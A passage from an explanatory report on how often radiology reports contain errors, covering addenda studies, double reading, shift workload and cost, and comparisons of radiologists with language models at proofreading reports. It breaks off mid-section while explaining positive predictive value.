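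The other 767 addenda corrected errors, many of them missed or misinterpreted abnormalities. Typographical errors, which included the wrong side, sex or age as well as misspellings, accounted for 136 addenda. Another 68 mainly corrected template errors, copying errors or reports issued for the wrong patient. Together, these 204 addenda amount to 0.21% of all reports, about a ninth of the Mayo Clinic's rate of material errors.

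Like any count of addenda, this one almost certainly understates the number of errors. The original author wrote 96% of the addenda, so a mistake was usually corrected only if the person who had missed it later became aware of it. Reports from emergency hours had addenda half as often as those from routine hours (0.69% against 1.35%), more likely because fewer people went back to them than because radiologists were twice as accurate during emergency hours. Radiologists with more than six years' experience had the highest addendum rate, 1.5% against about 0.9% for the others, but this may only mean that they reread more reports or admitted more mistakes.

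Patra and colleagues also checked the patients' records and classed 82% of all the addenda as having minor or no clinical impact. Radiologists issued the five critical addenda within a day and told the treating doctor directly, and none of the patients came to serious harm. The researchers classed corrections to the patient's sex as negligible because the referring doctor already knew it.

### Why recent rates run from 1 to 15 in 100

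Since 2025, several teams testing report checkers have also published error rates for ordinary reports. These rates differ tenfold, even though none of the reports contained planted errors.

| Reports | Share with an error | Stage | What counted | How researchers found the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 public American reports, Kim and colleagues | 1.4% | Final, leaving out any that doctors had marked as erroneous | Contradictions and wrong locations or numbers, but not typing errors | Doctors checked only the reports that software flagged |
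| 571,264 from Wuhan, Pan and colleagues | 4.2% | Final | Wording, mostly spelling | Nobody checked the full set by hand |
| 95,582 from Kunming, Wang and colleagues | 4.6% | After senior review | Errors in the text | Two senior radiologists reread the reports |
| 800 emergency reports from Guangzhou | 14.6% | Probably drafts | Wording, and findings missing from the impression | Senior radiologists checked only the reports that software flagged |

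The Guangzhou study's abstract describes its 800 reports as verified, but its methods section describes them as unverified. They were probably drafts, because the methods section also says that the researchers compared the software's output with the final reviewed versions, which would make little sense if the reports had already been final. A senior radiologist may well have corrected many of the 117 errors during review, and only the errors that remained afterwards would be comparable with Kunming's 4.6%.

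The definition of an error matters at least as much. In Guangzhou, 56 of the 117 errors were omissions. One example was an impression of "normal study" after findings that described thickened, partly fluid-filled sinuses, which some radiologists would leave out of the impression on purpose. Without the omissions, the rate falls to 7.6%. In Wuhan, there were 4.13 spelling mistakes per 100 reports, and all other types of error together affected at most 0.5% of reports. A definition like Kim and colleagues' would exclude most of the Wuhan errors, but excluding all spelling mistakes would be too generous in Chinese, where writing "business" for "upper lobe" counts as one.

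The American and Guangzhou counts are both lower bounds, because nobody looked for errors in the reports that the software passed. If the software caught a share *s* of the faulty reports, the true rate is the confirmed rate divided by *s*. The American rate of 1.4% would match Kunming's 4.6% if the software caught only 30% of the faulty reports. That is possible, but the exclusion of typing errors more likely explains most of the gap. Kim and colleagues tried three versions of the software, which found 12, 13 and 14 errors. Comparing them doesn't help to estimate *s*, because each version found everything that the less successful ones had found, and the results don't show how many errors all three missed.

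The American rate is also based on only 14 errors, and its confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 2.3%. The reports come from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients treated in intensive care at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The 2026 paper therefore describes radiologists' work from the same period as the older counts.

The much higher rate in Wuhan's separate sample of 1,000 reports, mentioned earlier, can probably be set aside, because the types of error in the sample make it very unlikely that it was representative. It had 3.5 side errors per 100 reports, about 55 times the rate in the full set (0.06 per 100). The rate of wrong units was almost 200 times as high, but the rate of spelling errors was only about seven times as high. If Pan and colleagues' software produced the full count, as seems likely, missed errors cannot explain these differences, because the software caught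 27 of the 35 side errors in the sample. The sample must have contained far more errors than ordinary reports do, so it gives no reason to multiply the 4.2% by twelve.

Differences in the kinds of scan explain little of the gap between the Wuhan and Guangzhou error rates. Longer reports offer more chances for a mistake, and at the Mayo Clinic, reports on CT and other cross-sectional scans were 3.4 times as likely to contain one as X-ray reports. In Wuhan, the error rate was 1.7% for X-rays, 4.3% for CT and 7.6% for MRI. The Guangzhou reports were half CT, a quarter MRI and a quarter X-ray. With that mixture, Wuhan's overall rate would have been 4.5% instead of 4.2%, still far below Guangzhou's 14.6%.

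The mistakes people worry about most, such as naming the wrong side, are much rarer, but their rates still differ between hospitals. In Wuhan, about one in 1,600 final reports had the wrong side. In Guangzhou, software found the wrong side in six of 800 reports that were probably drafts, or one in 133.

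## What expert review costs in time

Radiologists can catch more errors by reading scans twice or by proofreading each other's reports, but both take time away from new scans. An automated checker saves time only if it replaces checking that somebody already does. In a department where nobody proofreads signed reports, responding to the checker's flags is extra work.

### How many scans radiologists read twice

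In a national survey cited by Geijer and Geijer, Norwegian hospitals double read 33% of all examinations. The rate was 59% at university hospitals and 11% at hospitals that don't train radiologists. These figures are rough because department heads chose from broad bands, such as 1–33%, and the researchers used the middle of each band.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?* reports double-reading rates of 47% for MRI, 39% for CT, 24% for X-rays and 16% for ultrasound, and estimates that double reading took up 20–25% of consultants' working hours. That is about what one would expect if a second reading takes nearly as long as the first. A consultant who only read scans, and did one full second reading for every three first readings, would spend 25% of the time on second readings. Fewer than 10% of the departments recorded the discrepancies they found, so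 most spent this time without learning their error rates.

Departments that check only a sample usually choose a much smaller share. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* describes a provider in England that double reads a random 5% of the scans it reported as negative. These patients' lungs would otherwise not be checked again for two years. The provider took the 5% figure from an earlier trial in Yorkshire and says the double reading does not materially add to the workload. Based on the Norwegian figures, a 5% sample would take 3–4% of consultants' hours.

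### Why double reading did not become routine in the 1950s

The idea of reading every film twice dates from the first error studies. Researchers who compared types of chest film in the 1940s recommended that at least two people independently read every film in a mass survey. *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023), a history of the period, recounts that Yerushalmy tested double reading in 1950 and found that it reduced errors. Yerushalmy argued that it would also save money, because a missed case cost far more than another reading. Researchers in several other countries mostly agreed, but few hospitals adopted the practice. In 1955 two British radiologists complained in *The Lancet* that their country was still neglecting it.

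Lysen's explanations are partly speculative, but the first, that reading every film twice could almost double the workload, is hard to dispute. Cheaper readers might have helped. The Dutch tuberculosis researcher W. R. Griep reported in 1955 that two inexperienced chest specialists reading the same films could do as well as two experienced ones. But radiologists regarded diagnosis from X-rays as their own job, and using readers who were not doctors remained contentious.

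The experiments were also a poor model of daily work. Around 1960, researchers at Britain's National Coal Board wanted one doctor to read each miner's chest X-ray twice and another to read it once. Their statistical method required the first doctor's two readings to be independent, but doctors remembered doubtful films several months later. The researchers reduced inconsistencies more when doctors discussed the films together, and these discussions gradually became routine.

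### What a third reader added in 1978

In 1978, Hessel and colleagues studied whether extra readers were worth the money. According to Geijer and Geijer, eight radiologists independently read the same 100 chest X-rays, and the researchers combined the readings in various ways. The most effective method was pseudo-arbitration, in which two radiologists read each film and, if they disagree, a third radiologist's independent reading determines the result. The third radiologist doesn't know what the disagreement is about. This method cut errors by 37%, raised the number of correct readings by 18% and added 19% to the cost of each error-free reading.

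These percentages also imply that the films were hard to read. Assuming every reading was either right or wrong, errors could fall by 37% while correct readings rose by 18% only if a single reader got about a third of the films wrong. Pseudo-arbitration would then have raised the share of correct readings from 67% to 79%. The total cost must have risen by about 40%, because 1.18 × 1.19 is 1.40. Two readers cost twice as much as one, so Hessel's team presumably included expenses that stay the same with a second reader, such as taking the X-ray.

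With an error rate of one in three, the extra readers prevented one error for every eight films. At the 4% error rate often quoted for everyday work, the same 37% reduction would prevent one error for every 68 films, and the second radiologist would still have to read all 68. The 19% is therefore probably too low for a hospital's ordinary work.

### Busy shifts and errors

Radiologists now have many more images to interpret. McDonald, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Changes in Utilization and Technological Advancements of Cross-Sectional Imaging*, counted 1.5 million CT and MRI examinations at one institution between 1999 and 2010. Examinations a year rose by three-quarters and images rose tenfold. After adjusting for changes in staffing, each radiologist had to interpret 2.9 images a minute in 1999 and 16.1 in 2010. The 2010 rate is one image every three to four seconds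 of an eight-hour day.

The workload grew less than the image count suggests. The same data imply that each radiologist assigned to CT or MRI read about 12 examinations a day in both years, spending about 40 minutes on each. The average examination grew from about 110 images to about 640, but many of the extra images were presumably thinner slices of the same anatomy, which a radiologist scrolls through quickly.

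*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* reports a survey of 35 French radiologists in which 80% read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift, which leaves less than 12 minutes for each scan. The paper also cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%.

The most detailed figures on shift volume and errors come from *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024), which covers 643 errors by neuroradiologists at a large American teaching hospital from 2014 to 2020. The errors came from addenda and from reviews of earlier scans, three of which were picked at random for each neuroradiologist on each shift. The error rate was 1.34 per 1,000 scans on shifts with 19 scans or fewer, 1.88 with 20–28 and 2.6 with 29 or more. It reached 3.03 on shifts with 67–90 scans.

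Ivanovic and colleagues describe this last rate as 226% higher than the lowest, but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher. They also say that limiting shifts to 19 scans could cut the overall error rate of 2.36 by 57%. A fall from 2.36 to 1.34 is 43%, and even that assumes the number of scans caused the whole difference. They did not adjust for shift length, so some of the busiest shifts may just have been the longest. They also chose the dividing lines that separated the groups most sharply, which tends to exaggerate differences. But busy shifts may have included more simple scans, which would make any real effect look smaller.

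A 2023 analysis of errors from the same database, also led by Ivanovic, compared scans that were read with an error to scans that were not. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*, the neuroradiologists read an average of 50 scans on shifts with errors and 45.4 on other shifts. They also spent longer on the scans they got wrong, an average of 16.3 minutes compared with 14.8. Difficult scans probably take longer and lead to more errors, so the longer reading times do not show that reading faster would reduce errors. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that the odds of an error were 69% higher at weekends.

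Several studies suggest that radiologists make more errors when they are tired. Pesapane and colleagues cite a study of residents on 12-hour night shifts, who made 29% of their errors in the last two hours, compared with the 17% expected if errors were spread evenly over the shift. Radiology Business' *Radiologists make significantly more mistakes on the night shift* describes a Mayo Clinic study of 10,090 CT scans read by 32 radiologists. Errors that affected patients' care occurred in 2% of daytime scans, 2.5% of scans from the first half of the night and 3.7% from the second half.

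Other results are weaker. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a 2025 review, cites major discrepancy rates of 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels. For X-rays, ultrasound and other CT scans, the rates were 0.13% and 0.14%, a difference of one examination in 10,000. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, reviewers corrected a smaller share of reports at night than by day for 10 of the 14 juniors. Night and day shifts also differ in other ways, such as the number of interruptions and the kinds of patient, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of fatigue.

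If long and busy shifts do cause errors, then radiologists who take on extra checking may make more mistakes in their own reading. Hiring more radiologists would avoid this, but many places have too few. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology 2024 Workforce Census*, the British radiology workforce grew by 4.7% in 2024, while demand for CT and MRI grew by 8%. *UK radiology workforce gap widens* reports from the 2025 census that the country is short of more than 2,300 full-time consultants, or 32% of those it needs, and that the shortfall could reach 40% by 2030. The College uses these figures to argue for more staff, but even a much smaller shortfall would leave no room for double reading on the Norwegian scale.

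### What a minute of a radiologist's time costs

Kim and colleagues estimated the cost of radiologists' time in their multipass study from a 2024 pay survey, in which American diagnostic radiologists earned a median of $568,327 a year. Over a working year of 2,000 hours, that is $284 an hour, or $4.74 a minute. This excludes insurance and office space, so a hospital's full cost is higher.

If a senior radiologist proofreads the text of 100 reports a day at 60 seconds each, the work takes 100 minutes, about a fifth of an eight-hour day, and costs $474. Over 250 working days, the cost is about $118,000. If 4.6% of the reports contain an error, as in Kunming, about five reports a day are faulty. Even a proofreader who caught all of them would spend more than 20 minutes, or about $100, for each one found.

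Rereading the images of 100 CT or MRI examinations would take far longer. The neuroradiologists in Ivanovic's 2023 analysis took about 15 minutes per scan. Ivanovic and colleagues cite British guidance that a radiologist should read at most six CT or MRI examinations an hour, or two if they are complex, and Japanese guidance that sets the limit at four an hour.

| Task | Time for each report | Time for 100 reports | Cost at $4.74 a minute |
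|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading the text, fast | 30 seconds | 50 minutes | $237 |
| Proofreading the text, as in the example | 60 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes | $474 |
| Proofreading the text, slow | 2 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | $948 |
| Rereading CT or MRI at the British limit | 10 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | $4,740 |
| Rereading CT or MRI at the Japanese limit | 15 minutes | 25 hours | $7,110 |

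At 15 minutes a scan, rereading takes 15 times as long as proofreading at 60 seconds a report, and would keep three radiologists busy all day. The ratio would be much smaller for plain X-rays, which radiologists read quickly.

The proofreading times in the table come from experiments. Kim and colleagues took the 30, 60 and 120 seconds from earlier studies and say that researchers still need to measure the time in real use. Someone proofreading in an experiment can work without interruption and usually doesn't have to correct the errors they find. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites evidence that radiologists at work can face an interruption every 4 to 12 minutes. A radiologist who notices that a signed report says "left" in one place and "right" in another also has to open the scan, find out which is correct and write an addendum. But a bored proofreader with 100 reports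 to get through might skim each one in 20 seconds and catch fewer errors.

With an automated checker, a radiologist reads only the flagged reports. The best version of Kim and colleagues' software flagged 88 of 1,000. Reviewing those at 60 seconds each would take 88 minutes and cost $417, plus $5.57 to run the software. Proofreading all 1,000 reports would take almost 17 hours and cost $4,740. Since 14 of the flags were correct, the radiologist would spend about six minutes per error found. Proofreading every report would take about 71 minutes per error if it found only the same 14, though it might also find errors in the 912 reports that the software passed.

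A department saves that money only if it currently pays a radiologist to proofread every report, and few do. Kim and colleagues also claim a more modest saving of $497 per 1,000 reports, compared with a simpler version of their software that flagged 192 of them. For a radiologist who signs 100 reports a day without a proofreader, their checker would add about nine flags a day. Each flag may also take longer than 60 seconds to review, because the software has already filtered out the most obvious false alarms and left those that need more thought.

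Proofreaders don't have to be radiologists. The Mayo Clinic's transcriptionists presumably cost much less than $4.74 a minute, and a hospital considering an automated checker could compare its cost with theirs. Neither would save much time for an attending who signs a resident's draft, because the attending still has to read the draft against the images.

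## Radiologists and language models on the same proofreading task

Kim and colleagues took their proofreading times from earlier experiments in which people and a language model looked for errors in the same reports. Five such comparisons have appeared since 2024, and in each the model did about as well as the average radiologist or better. But the human readers caught anywhere from a third to 95% of the errors, so a model could match the radiologists in one experiment with a score that would be poor in another. Much of this variation comes from where the researchers got their errors and what counted as finding one.

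### Planted errors

Radiologists in Cologne have the best published scores. A team led by Roman Gertz at the city's university hospital collected 200 reports on X-rays, CT and MRI and planted 150 errors in 100 of them. According to *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), two senior radiologists found an average of 134 errors (89.3%), while two attendings and two residents averaged 120 (80.0%). The better senior radiologist found 142 (94.7%), so the other must have found about 126.

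GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, found 124 of the 150 errors (82.7%), and the six radiologists averaged just under 125. On that basis, RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024) reported comparable performance. Only the better senior radiologist significantly outperformed the model.

The fastest radiologist took 25 seconds per report, and GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?* gives average times of 43 seconds for attendings, 51 for seniors and 67 for residents. Gertz's team put the cost of checking a report at $0.42 for the cheapest radiologist and $0.03 for GPT-4, but did not include the cost of integrating the model into a hospital's reporting system.

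Half the reports in this test contained an error, so readers had more reason to keep looking than they do in ordinary work, where errors are rarer. In Kunming, about one signed report in 22 contained an error, and software found an error in one in 71 of the Boston reports that Kim and colleagues used for their multipass study.

The head CT study by Kim and colleagues also used planted errors, but its human readers did much worse. The researchers took 300 head CT reports from the same Boston database and made a faulty version of each. They used 200 of the 600 texts to refine GPT-4's instructions and the other 400 to test it. The human readers, who included radiologists and neurologists, caught between 33% and 69% of the factual errors (wrong locations and numbers), while GPT-4 caught 89%. On additions, omissions and substitutions, the readers did about as well as GPT-4, and some radiologists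 did better.

The researchers' explanation, quoted in Health Imaging's *GPT-4 can proofread radiology reports for a penny apiece*, is that a factual error often changes only a few characters and leaves the sentence coherent. Even an experienced doctor can miss such an error, because "a small bleed on the left" reads as smoothly as "a small bleed on the right". GPT-4 had a different weakness, missing more errors in reports with more items in the impression.

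The readers took 82–121 seconds per report, and GPT-4 took about 16. The reports GPT-4 checked averaged 300 words. If the readers' reports were as long, the readers covered 150 to 220 words a minute. That is an ordinary speed for careful reading, and they could hardly have gone much faster without skimming.

Kim and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on 10,000 head CT reports that doctors had deemed free of errors. It found 96 real errors, but only 5% of its flags were correct, which implies about 1,800 false alarms, or 18 per 100 reports. In their multipass paper, they restate the result as 6% of flags correct and roughly 15 false alarms for each real error, which would mean about 1,400 false alarms, or 14 per 100 reports. The share of correct flags was low largely because real errors were so rare. The researchers thought 14% of the false alarms were potentially useful. Nobody proofread all 10,000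 reports by hand, so there is no human false alarm rate to compare with GPT-4's and no count of the errors it missed.

### How much the instructions matter

Twelve radiologists at the hospital in Guangzhou read the same 100 emergency reports, half of which contained planted errors, 64 errors in all. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* splits the radiologists into two groups of six.

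| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior radiologists | 73% and 72% | 94% and 84% |
| Two attendings | 69% and 66% | 70% and 69% |
| Two residents | 41% and 36% | 53% and 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 84% |

The researchers compared the first group with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, when it had only written instructions. They compared the second group with the same model when it also had six example reports, five of them with errors. The study's abstract gives the radiologists' results only for the second comparison, in which they caught 52–94% of the errors. The range for all twelve radiologists is 36–94%.

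The second group found an average of 45 errors and the first group 38 in the same reports. According to the study, the groups worked under simulated versions of the model's two conditions, so the second group may have seen the examples too. If so, the examples may have helped people as well as the model. Otherwise, the second group was better at proofreading, and DeepSeek-R1 would have compared more favorably with the first group.

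With the six examples, DeepSeek-R1 found 54 errors, up from 39. Nine of the 15 additional errors were omissions, and the model found all 12 omissions with the examples but only 3 without them. The examples probably showed the model which omissions the researchers would count as errors. They helped xAI's Grok 3 much less, raising its total from 34 errors to 36.

The study included only 64 errors, too few to distinguish statistically between readers whose scores were quite far apart. The researchers found no significant difference between DeepSeek-R1, when given examples, and any senior radiologist or attending in the second group. DeepSeek-R1 missed 10 errors, while one of those radiologists missed 4 and another missed 20.

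The radiologists raised false alarms on 2–8% of the reports. DeepSeek-R1 was within that range, at 4% without the examples and 5% with them. But in an earlier stage of the study, when the researchers were choosing between five models, it raised false alarms on 16.5% of 200 similar reports without examples. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 33 reports in 200 and 4 in 100, so the 4% may not be a good guide to how the model would behave elsewhere.

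Two readers with the same score can catch different errors. The Guangzhou researchers calculated kappa for every pair of readers and got values from 0.02 to 0.66. The lowest was for the two attendings in the first group, who caught 44 and 42 of the errors but agreed about as often as expected by chance. If their misses were independent, the two together would have caught about 89% of the errors, more than DeepSeek-R1 did with or without examples. Hospitals rarely pay for even one proofreader, but comparing a model with single readers understates what people can do together.

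The researchers also tried the model, with its examples, on 100 reports from two other hospitals. Half of these had failed quality control, and they contained 60 errors. DeepSeek-R1 caught 95% of them, an attending 72% and a resident 62%.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RadCoT*, also found that instructions make a large difference, this time with real errors. They took 1,170 errors from the quality records of a Beijing hospital and gave the reports to seven models, first with a simple request to list the errors and then with a six-step routine. The routine told the model to check anatomy, then measurements, then whether the sections agreed, then the impression against the findings, and finally completeness and terminology. They scored the models by F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV into one number with a maximum of 1:

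F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

The average F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.85. For errors of interpretation, such as an impression that recommends only observation for a large lung mass, it rose from 0.57 to 0.75. A published score therefore depends on both the model and its instructions, and a hospital that writes its own instructions may get a very different result.

### Errors that somebody had already corrected

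Zhou and colleagues tested readers in Wenzhou on errors that radiologists had made in ordinary work. They mixed 100 faulty reports, containing 120 errors, with 100 error-free ones and gave them to eight people. The two senior radiologists caught 76% and 80% of the errors, and the two junior radiologists 78% and 82%. Two doctors from other specialties caught 65% and 67%. Two readers who were not doctors caught 46% and 30%.

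The radiologists' false-positive rates averaged 0% for the seniors and 1% for the juniors, compared with 13% for the other doctors and 17% for the readers who were not doctors. DeepSeek-R1 caught 83% of the errors with a false-positive rate of 3%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 80% with a rate of 4%.

DeepSeek-R1 and the radiologists found about the same number of clinically significant errors, and the model's small overall lead came from minor ones. Zhou and colleagues classed an error as clinically significant if it could change the meaning of the report and mislead the treating doctor. Their percentages imply that 85 of the 120 errors were significant. DeepSeek-R1 found 68 of these, and the four radiologists found between 66 and 69. Of the 35 minor errors, DeepSeek-R1 found 32, and the two senior radiologists found 24 and 27.

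The models and the radiologists also missed different kinds of errors. Nineteen of the errors were additions, meaning text that should not have been in the report. DeepSeek-R1 found 10 of them, while three of the four radiologists found between 15 and 17. The models tended to overlook template sentences describing normal findings that a radiologist had failed to delete. DeepSeek-R1 did better on wrong words, finding 25 of 27, while the radiologists found between 19 and 24.

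Zhou and colleagues' answer key may have favoured DeepSeek-R1. A junior radiologist marked the errors in each report, language models including DeepSeek-R1 suggested any that the radiologist had missed, and a senior radiologist accepted or rejected the suggestions. An error that only DeepSeek-R1 noticed could therefore enter the key, and the model would probably notice it again in the test. An error that both DeepSeek-R1 and the junior radiologist missed would probably not have entered the key unless the senior radiologist happened to spot it, so a reader who found it in the test would have got no credit. DeepSeek-R1 found 100 errors in the test and the senior radiologists averaged 94, so about six errors that only DeepSeek-R1 had noticed would be enough to explain the gap.

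The source of the errors may have favoured the radiologists. The test drew on a file of modified reports, so someone at the hospital had already noticed most of the errors. Mistakes that everyone had overlooked, which are presumably the hardest to see, had little chance of being included.

DeepSeek-R1 was also slow, taking 83 seconds per report (4.62 hours for all 200) because it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The human readers apparently took 28–65 seconds per report (1.56–3.6 hours in total), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 8 seconds per report.

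Zhou and colleagues also planted 148 errors in 100 English reports, but didn't test human readers on them. DeepSeek-R1 caught 94% of the planted errors, 83% of the real errors in the Wenzhou test and 89% in a larger set of real errors. Zhou and colleagues warn that planted errors may be less subtle than real ones. The reports were in different languages, so the comparison can't show how much easier the planted errors were.

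### Errors that had got past a senior radiologist

The selection in Kunming had the opposite effect, because every error had remained after a senior radiologist's review. Wang and colleagues selected 300 faulty reports containing 335 errors and gave them to three radiologists and to Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Reader | Errors found and correctly classified | Seconds per X-ray report | Seconds per CT report | Seconds per MRI report |
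|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 10 years' experience | 223 (67%) | 29 | 64 | 75 |
| Radiologist, 6 years | 178 (53%) | 33 | 71 | 79 |
| Radiologist, 3 years | 152 (45%) | 37 | 81 | 85 |
| Qwen3 | 320 (96%) | 6 | 7 | 5 |

No other comparison shows such a wide gap over a whole set of errors, and the scoring accounts for some of it. Readers got credit for an error only if they assigned it to the right one of five categories. If the findings describe a fracture of the right tibia and the impression puts it on the left, one radiologist might call this a confusion of sides and another an inconsistency between the two sections. Wang and colleagues treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so only one answer would count. The radiologists had practised on five reports. The figures of 45–67% are therefore a lower limit on the share of errors they noticed, which matters more to a hospital that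 wants errors corrected than whether they chose the right category.

The test also contained no error-free reports, so it could not show how many false alarms the radiologists would raise. The measure did not penalise extra answers either, so a reader who ticked all five categories for every report would have scored 100%.

Wang and colleagues picked Qwen3 from five candidates, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest models in any of these studies. They chose it for its accuracy, as it labeled 96% of 10,000 reports correctly. But software that never flagged anything would have scored about 95%, so Qwen3's selection is weak evidence that it was better than the newer models.

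All of Qwen3's scores depend on two senior radiologists, with 18 and 21 years' experience, who decided which reports contained errors. Each independently read 95,582 reports from the main hospital and 44,839 from a second one. At the pace of the fastest radiologist in the test, adjusted for the mix of X-ray, CT and MRI reports, that would take each of them about 2,400 hours, more than a working year. If they read faster, they may have missed errors. An error they both missed would count as a false alarm if Qwen3 flagged it and as a correct pass if it didn't.

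Their agreement figures nevertheless suggest that they proofread very well. Before they discussed their differences, the two disagreed on about 1,980 of the 95,582 reports. The study's measure of positive agreement implies that both had marked about 3,800 as faulty. The final count was 4,431, so if it included every report that both had marked, they judged about 630 of the disputed reports to be faulty and cleared about 1,350. On average, each had originally marked 93% of the reports finally counted as faulty and had wrongly marked 0.7% of the clean ones.

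Those numbers are not far from Qwen3's sensitivity and specificity, both 99%. They are also the only figures in these studies for people proofreading at the error rate of ordinary work. They overstate the labellers' accuracy, because the labellers wrote the answer key themselves and an error they both missed could not count against them. Even so, their 93% is far above the 45–67% of the three test radiologists. The labellers only had to notice that a report was faulty, while the test radiologists had to find and classify each error in it. The labellers were also more experienced. The study can't separate these effects.

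### Which errors the models miss

A model's accuracy varies widely between kinds of error, which its overall score doesn't show. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues made four altered copies of each of 256 reports, with a different kind of error in each copy, and asked two models whether each of the 1,024 copies contained an error. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered correctly for 66.5% of the copies and Meta's Llama 3.3 for 54.0%.

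| Planted error | Example | CT | MRI | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong anatomical place | Brain lesion moved from the right side to the left | 82% | 49% | 79% |
| Physically impossible finding | Calcifications in the brain become "metal calcifications" | 46% | 34% | 48% |
| Contradiction affecting the diagnosis | "Stable" cancer becomes "progressive" | 88% | 71% | 75% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | Urgent CT scan after a normal chest X-ray | 72% | 80% | 85% |

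GPT-4.1 caught 41% of the impossible findings and 79% of the contradictions. It would have looked nearly as good as Gertz's radiologists in a study that planted only contradictions, and useless in one that planted only impossible findings. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues suggest that language models can't tell a medically impossible sentence from a plausible one.

They also say that a radiologist would immediately recognise the impossible findings. That may be true of a radiologist who stops to think about metal in the brain, but no radiologists took the test. The two who checked the planted errors knew that each copy contained one. Someone proofreading a hundred reports might well miss the word "metal", just as Kim and colleagues' readers missed many wrong locations and numbers in head CT reports.

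Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues take their human benchmark from the Cologne study, citing a detection rate of 82.7% for radiologists. That was GPT-4's score, and the radiologists averaged 83%. The mistake barely changes the benchmark, but the errors in the Cologne study were of different kinds from those in their own test, so a score on one set is weak evidence of performance on the other.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the researchers gave it a plain instruction with no examples. Adding examples improved results in Guangzhou, which suggests that better instructions could raise GPT-4.1's scores, and newer models may do better still. The test also contained no clean reports, so a model that flagged every report as containing an error would have scored 100%. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues have made their reports public, so other researchers could test both newer models and radiologists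 on them.

Salam and colleagues also found that detection depended on the kind of error, though less strongly. They planted 397 errors in 100 reports, between two and seven in each, and left another 20 unchanged. GPT-4o caught 88% of the errors and GPT-4 caught 83%. Llama 3 and Mixtral, which a hospital can run on its own computers, caught 79% and 73%. Across the four models, sensitivity was 88% for wrong numbers and units but 70% for errors of interpretation.

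The models raised only one false alarm in 80 checks of the clean reports, when Llama 3 flagged a correct description of a spinal operation. But Salam and colleagues did not count suggestions for improvement as false alarms, such as GPT-4o's advice to measure a hernia in more than one direction. In their multipass study, Kim and colleagues counted even correctly flagged typing errors as false positives. The two teams could therefore report very different false alarm rates for the same software. Salam and colleagues had no human readers, so their study doesn't show how well a radiologist would have done on reports with a median of four errors.

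GPT-4o's results show how much these tests differ in difficulty. It caught 33% of the planted errors in the first stage in Guangzhou, 76% of the real errors in Wenzhou and 88% of the planted errors in Salam and colleagues' study. A hospital should therefore not compare a radiologist's score from one study with a model's score from another, because the tests can easily differ more than the readers do.

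### Human scores side by side

The model scores will go out of date sooner than the human ones. Companies have already released newer models than these studies tested, while radiologists are unlikely to have become much better at proofreading since 2024.

Experience helped a great deal in the Guangzhou and Kunming studies. In Wenzhou the junior radiologists did slightly better than the seniors, and in Cologne the residents did as well as the attendings. Most ranks had only two people per study, so one unusually careful resident can erase the difference between ranks. The slowest radiologists were not the most accurate. Those in Guangzhou took 109–193 seconds per report, at least twice as long as the Cologne averages for seniors and attendings, and most caught a smaller share of the errors.

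In the table, false alarms are the share of reports wrongly flagged, except for the Wenzhou study, where they are the study's false-positive rate. The last column gives the main model's sensitivity in the same test.

| Study | Readers | Errors caught | False alarms | Time per report | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*: planted errors, half of reports faulty | 2 seniors | 84% and 95% | Not in abstract | 51 s | GPT-4: 83% |
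| | 2 attendings | 80% on average | Not in abstract | 43 s | |
| | 2 residents | 80% on average | Not in abstract | 67 s | |
| Kim and colleagues, head CT: planted factual errors | Radiologists and neurologists | 33–69% | Not in abstract | 82–121 s | GPT-4: 89% |
| *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*: planted errors, half of reports faulty | 4 seniors | 72–94% | 2–5% | 109–193 s for all 12 | DeepSeek-R1: 61% or 84% |
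| | 4 attendings | 66–70% | 4–8% | | |
| | 4 residents | 36–53% | 2–5% | | |
| Zhou and colleagues: real errors, half of reports faulty | 2 senior radiologists | 76% and 80% | 0% | About 28–65 s for all 8 | DeepSeek-R1: 83% |
| | 2 junior radiologists | 78% and 82% | 1% | | |
| | 2 other doctors | 65% and 67% | 13% | | |
| | 2 readers who were not doctors | 30% and 46% | 17% | | |
| Wang and colleagues: real errors, all reports faulty, right category required | 3 radiologists | 45–67% | Not measured | 56–68 s | Qwen3: 96% |
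| Wang and colleagues: routine reports, 4.6% faulty | 2 senior labellers | About 93% of faulty reports, by their own answer key | About 0.7% of clean reports | Not given | Qwen3: 99% |

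## How rare errors turn into false alarms

DeepSeek-R1 had a false-positive rate of 3% in the Wenzhou test, where half the reports contained an error. In ordinary work nearly all reports are error-free, so a checker has many more chances to raise a false alarm and far fewer to find an error. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged reports that contain an error, therefore falls even if the software works exactly as well as in the test.

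### Working out the PPV

A checker correctly flags a share of the faulty reports equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly flags a share of the error-free ones equal to 1 minus its specificity. The PPV is therefore:

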